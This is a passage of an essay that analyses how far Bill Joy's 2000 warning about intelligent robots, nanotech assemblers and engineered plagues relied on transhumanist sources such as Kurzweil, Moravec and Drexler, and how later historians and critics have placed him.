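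Joy wrote that, in his own experience, the ability of his machines to "think" was "so clearly absent" that intelligent robots had always seemed very far off. He changed his mind because of the hardware forecasts. That may have been reasonable, since a programmer's experience of slow machines is a poor guide to fast ones, but it means that he was deferring to Kurzweil and Moravec, so his expertise gave their date no extra support.

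Joy did even less to check the claims about assemblers. Hasslacher's news was about circuits, and Joy's essay does not mention asking the physicists who had doubted nanotechnology whether they had changed their minds.

Joy's fear of plagues owed much less to transhumanists. Besides Herbert's novel and Meselson's talk, his endnotes cite Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*, a journalist's book about emerging diseases, though he used it only for the history of drug resistance. Biologists and arms-control experts could worry about engineered diseases without being interested in mind uploading. But Kurzweil's book also contains an engineered plague, and Joy wrote that he "suddenly remembered" Herbert's novel while thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec. They seem to have revived an old fear rather than given him a new one. Joy was not a biologist, though, so his agreement with Meselson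 added little to what Meselson had said.

Joy knew a lot about how complicated systems go wrong. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he said he worried less about a "James Bond megalomaniac" than about an ordinary business venture that ended in disaster. This is a natural fear for someone who had spent his career finding mistakes in software written by well-meaning people. It also differs from Kurzweil's view that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was a bigger danger than an accident. But Joy was not consistent, since at Stanford he had dwelt on disturbed people making germs in basements.

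Joy's first-hand experience with software gave him good reason to think that intelligent robots, if anyone built them, would not behave as planned. It was therefore evidence that powerful machines would be dangerous, but not evidence about whether anyone would build them.

Joy got another part of that inference, Kaczynski's argument about dependence, from a tradition hostile to technology. Kaczynski's argument applied Jacques Ellul's idea that people do not control technology, which Ellul had reached without forecasting intelligent machines. Moravec, who welcomed the robots, and Kaczynski, who hated the whole technological system, both thought people would lose control of their future. They reached this conclusion by different arguments, and it is the clearest case of independent agreement among Joy's sources. But Kaczynski had only asked his readers to suppose that the machines would exist,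 so his agreement with Moravec is not evidence of when they will.

### Why he thought it would be bad

Joy's judgement that the outcome would be bad was his own, and the opposite of Moravec's. He thought his grandmother, a nurse for almost seventy years, would have found it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when people could hardly make simple things work. He told Walker much the same, and added that if people created silicon life and let it evolve, "it won't be human for long".

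Joy also drew on the French writer Jacques Attali, who described how people had dreamed in turn of eternity, liberty and equality, and proposed fraternity as a fourth ideal. Joy wrote that this helped him see what was wrong with Kurzweil's dream of a technological eternity. He preferred fraternity, in which people's happiness depends on the happiness of others.

These views help to rule out wishful thinking as the reason Joy believed that robots would replace people, but they are not evidence that robots will. A sceptic might suspect that Kurzweil believed in near immortality because he wanted it. Joy did not want it, but he still found the forecast credible. Fear can also mislead people, though, and Joy was relying on figures from people who were hopeful.

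### A verdict on each premise

| Part of Joy's argument | Independent of transhumanist sources? | What his agreement added |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power will keep growing until 2030 | Partly | The opinion of a chip designer who had expected growth to slow |
| Intelligent robots are possible by 2030 | No | Almost nothing, since his own experience suggested otherwise |
| Assemblers are likely within 20 years | No | Almost nothing |
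| Someone could engineer a plague | Mostly | A wider audience for a danger that biologists already knew about |
| Complex systems fail in unexpected ways | Yes | More than twenty years of first-hand experience |
| Robots would outcompete people | No | Agreement with Moravec's argument, but no new evidence for it |
| People would come to depend on machines | Yes, though he read the argument in Kurzweil's book | Support from someone who disliked Kaczynski's politics and crimes |
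| Replacing humanity would be bad | Yes | Nothing about whether it will happen |

Joy's essay therefore gave well-informed readers a better reason to expect trouble if these technologies arrived, but hardly any new reason to expect robots or assemblers to arrive. It contributed less than an independent discovery of the danger would have, but more than a famous person repeating earlier claims. Readers who had never heard of Drexler or Moravec learned much more from it, because the premises Joy borrowed were also new to them.

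### Whether the forecasts were transhumanist

It is only partly fair for this verdict to count Moravec as a transhumanist source. Transhumanism is a view about what people should do with technology. An estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second doesn't include such a view, and someone who dreads the result can use the same arithmetic, as Joy did.

Moravec first made his brain estimate in 1974, fourteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*, because his robot was too slow to see. The Extropians learned from Moravec, so Joy could take a forecast from him without taking it from their movement. But by the late 1990s Moravec was speaking at their conferences and writing for their journal, and his hopes for "mind children" were close to theirs. Joy rejected the claim that people should "bow out", which came from Moravec's values rather than from the laboratory work behind his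 estimate.

Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to separate from his hopes. Growth in computing power does not depend on what anyone wants, but his prediction that most people would merge with machines depends on how attractive they would find the idea, and he found it very attractive. Whether uploading would make people nearly immortal depends on whether a copy is the same person, which hardware trends cannot settle. Joy accepted Kurzweil's hardware forecasts but doubted that uploading would bring near immortality.

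Drexler's assemblers were an engineering proposal, but some of his early supporters badly needed them to work. McCray reports that people who planned to have their bodies frozen were among the first to embrace nanotechnology. They had largely left open how future doctors would revive them until Drexler proposed molecular machines that could repair frozen tissue. Their enthusiasm was weak evidence that assemblers would work, because they had a strong motive to believe it.

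McCray aptly calls people like Drexler and Kurzweil "visioneers", who worked out detailed engineering for a future they also promoted. A visioneer's hopes may explain why he asked a question, but they don't determine whether his calculations are right.

### Whether Kurzweil and Moravec agreed independently

The publicity quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* presented Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as independent, as did Hofstadter's announcement of the Stanford symposium. Joy read both books within a few months, and it would have been natural for him to take the second as confirmation of the first.

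In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci and his co-author Simon Robinson see a much closer relationship between Moravec and Kurzweil, in which Moravec did the seminal work and Kurzweil popularised it. But they are mainly describing the two men's shared themes, and they give Kurzweil too little credit for his own calculations.

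But Kurzweil and Moravec named similar dates because both relied on the same trend in computing power, not because of those calculations. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differed 200-fold. If the trend had stopped, both forecasts would have been wrong.

Joy's other main source, Drexler, was also connected to Kurzweil. According to McCray, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky was Kurzweil's mentor at MIT, wrote the introduction to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and later supervised Drexler's doctoral work. Minsky's approval of both men cannot count as two separate endorsements, though these ties do not mean that they got their ideas from him. On the question of timing, Joy's three main technical sources amount to fewer than three independent ones.

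### Where historians and critics put him

Geraci argues that the forecasts have origins much older than transhumanism, and that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed their structure from Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. Believers in those accounts feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect a new one, where they will have better bodies. In what Geraci calls "Apocalyptic AI", people feel alienated by their slow, mortal biology and expect to live as uploaded minds in a world of computation. On this reading, Joy kept the idea that the world could end but rejected the heaven that was supposed to follow.

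The striking resemblance does not prove borrowing. Anyone who predicts that something enormous will soon change human life, even an astronomer who has spotted a large asteroid, will sound a little like a prophet.

Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political ideas, finds more variety within transhumanism. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) distinguishes three transhumanist conceptions of the future, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. Her chapter *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers visions ranging from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. If she is right, Joy's warning of extinction does not by itself make him an outsider, because transhumanists issued such warnings too. But the chapter describes transhumanists who want to reduce the risk of extinction to preserve intelligence and civilisation, whereas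 Joy wanted to preserve human beings and would not have counted a civilisation of robots as a success.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru take a harsher view. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that runs from transhumanism and Extropianism to effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres adds that both the people who promote AI and those who fear it will destroy humanity have their origins in these movements. By that standard, Joy's alarm was a disagreement within the movements.

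In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the two sides share assumptions but denies that this gives them one ideology. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. The comparison fits Joy well, since he shared Kurzweil's view of what machines might soon do but rejected his view of what people should want.

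Torres's own position also shows how little a shared assumption proves. Torres is one of transhumanism's fiercest critics, yet shares Joy's belief that new technology could destroy humanity. Brennan quotes Torres as saying that a global catastrophe is almost certain at the current rate of technological development, and that people should slow or completely halt innovation. This proposal goes further than Joy's relinquishment.

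In a working paper, Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruists turned transhumanism's optimism into a concern for safety while still advocating the same technologies. This argument cannot explain Joy's alarm, because he wrote before effective altruism existed and wanted people to stop developing some of them altogether.

Some recent histories of these fears leave Joy out. The physicist Richard Jones does so in Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker's 2025 book about Silicon Valley's beliefs. Jones traces worries about a runaway machine intelligence to bloggers of the 2000s who had started as enthusiasts. Aeon's *Techno-pipe dreams* includes Joy as someone who learned from Drexler's ideas that nanotechnology had a dark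 side. It compares the gray goo of the late 1990s with the superintelligent AI that people fear now.

Longer histories usually start with scientists who wrote well before the Extropians. Alan Turing said in a lecture around 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In a 1960 passage that Harris quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared an intelligent machine to a slave and observed that the more intelligent a slave is, "the more he will insist on his own way of doing things". A few years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Geraci and Robinson include Good among the forerunners of Moravec and Kurzweil but do not mention Joy.

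A history of AI safety can reasonably leave Joy out, because he said so little about how to control a machine's goals. But these earlier writers also weaken the idea that he made a mainstream discovery of the danger, since mainstream scientists had made it about forty years before, without Moore's law or help from transhumanists. Even they were not wholly independent. Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel in which people destroy their machines for fear that the machines will evolve and master them. Joy owed something to Butler too, since he quoted a book by George Dyson that took its title from Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines".

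### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

None of this shows whether Joy was right, because where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Joy made this point about Kaczynski, whom he called a Luddite before adding that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument". The subheading of Reason's *Joy, to the World* calls Joy's essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", but neither his fame nor his work on Unix is a reason to accept or reject it.

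The later record supports this. Joy took the ideas of both assemblers and intelligent machines from people with transhumanist hopes. Nobody has built an assembler, but AI was proving difficult theorems by 2026. A reader in 2000 who dismissed everything that came from transhumanists would have been right about assemblers and badly wrong about AI.

The origin of a belief does matter when its holders would probably have believed it whether or not it was true. According to Jones, Becker thinks fear of death is behind much of the hope for technological salvation, and reports Kurzweil's claim that anyone who lives to 2029 will have the chance to live another 500 years. If Kurzweil believes this because he is afraid of dying, his confidence is not evidence about medicine. That removes a reason to trust him, but to show that the forecast is wrong, a critic has to look at the medicine. Jones does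 this when he points out that American life expectancy stopped rising after 2014 and that diseases such as dementia still have no cure.

Jones treats Drexler in the same way. He thinks American scientists marginalised Drexler unfairly, and credits him with seeing early on that living cells prove complicated machines can work at that scale. He rejects Drexler's mechanical version because its technical problems remain unsolved and because no one outside the United States has made it work either. Jones argues that if a billion dollars a year for a decade could have done so, someone in Europe or Asia would have succeeded. Drexler's supporters blame the scientific establishment for holding the work back, but American academic politics had no power over laboratories there. The lack of success abroad is much better evidence against assemblers than the idea's popularity among people who hoped to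 be cryonically frozen.

In 2000 few of Joy's readers could judge whether assemblers were possible or how much computing power a mind needed, so they had to rely on who believed these premises and why. It therefore mattered a great deal that Joy had taken them from others. A reader in 2026 depends less on the source, because they can look up the price of a graphics card and ask a chemist how far anyone has got in building an assembler.
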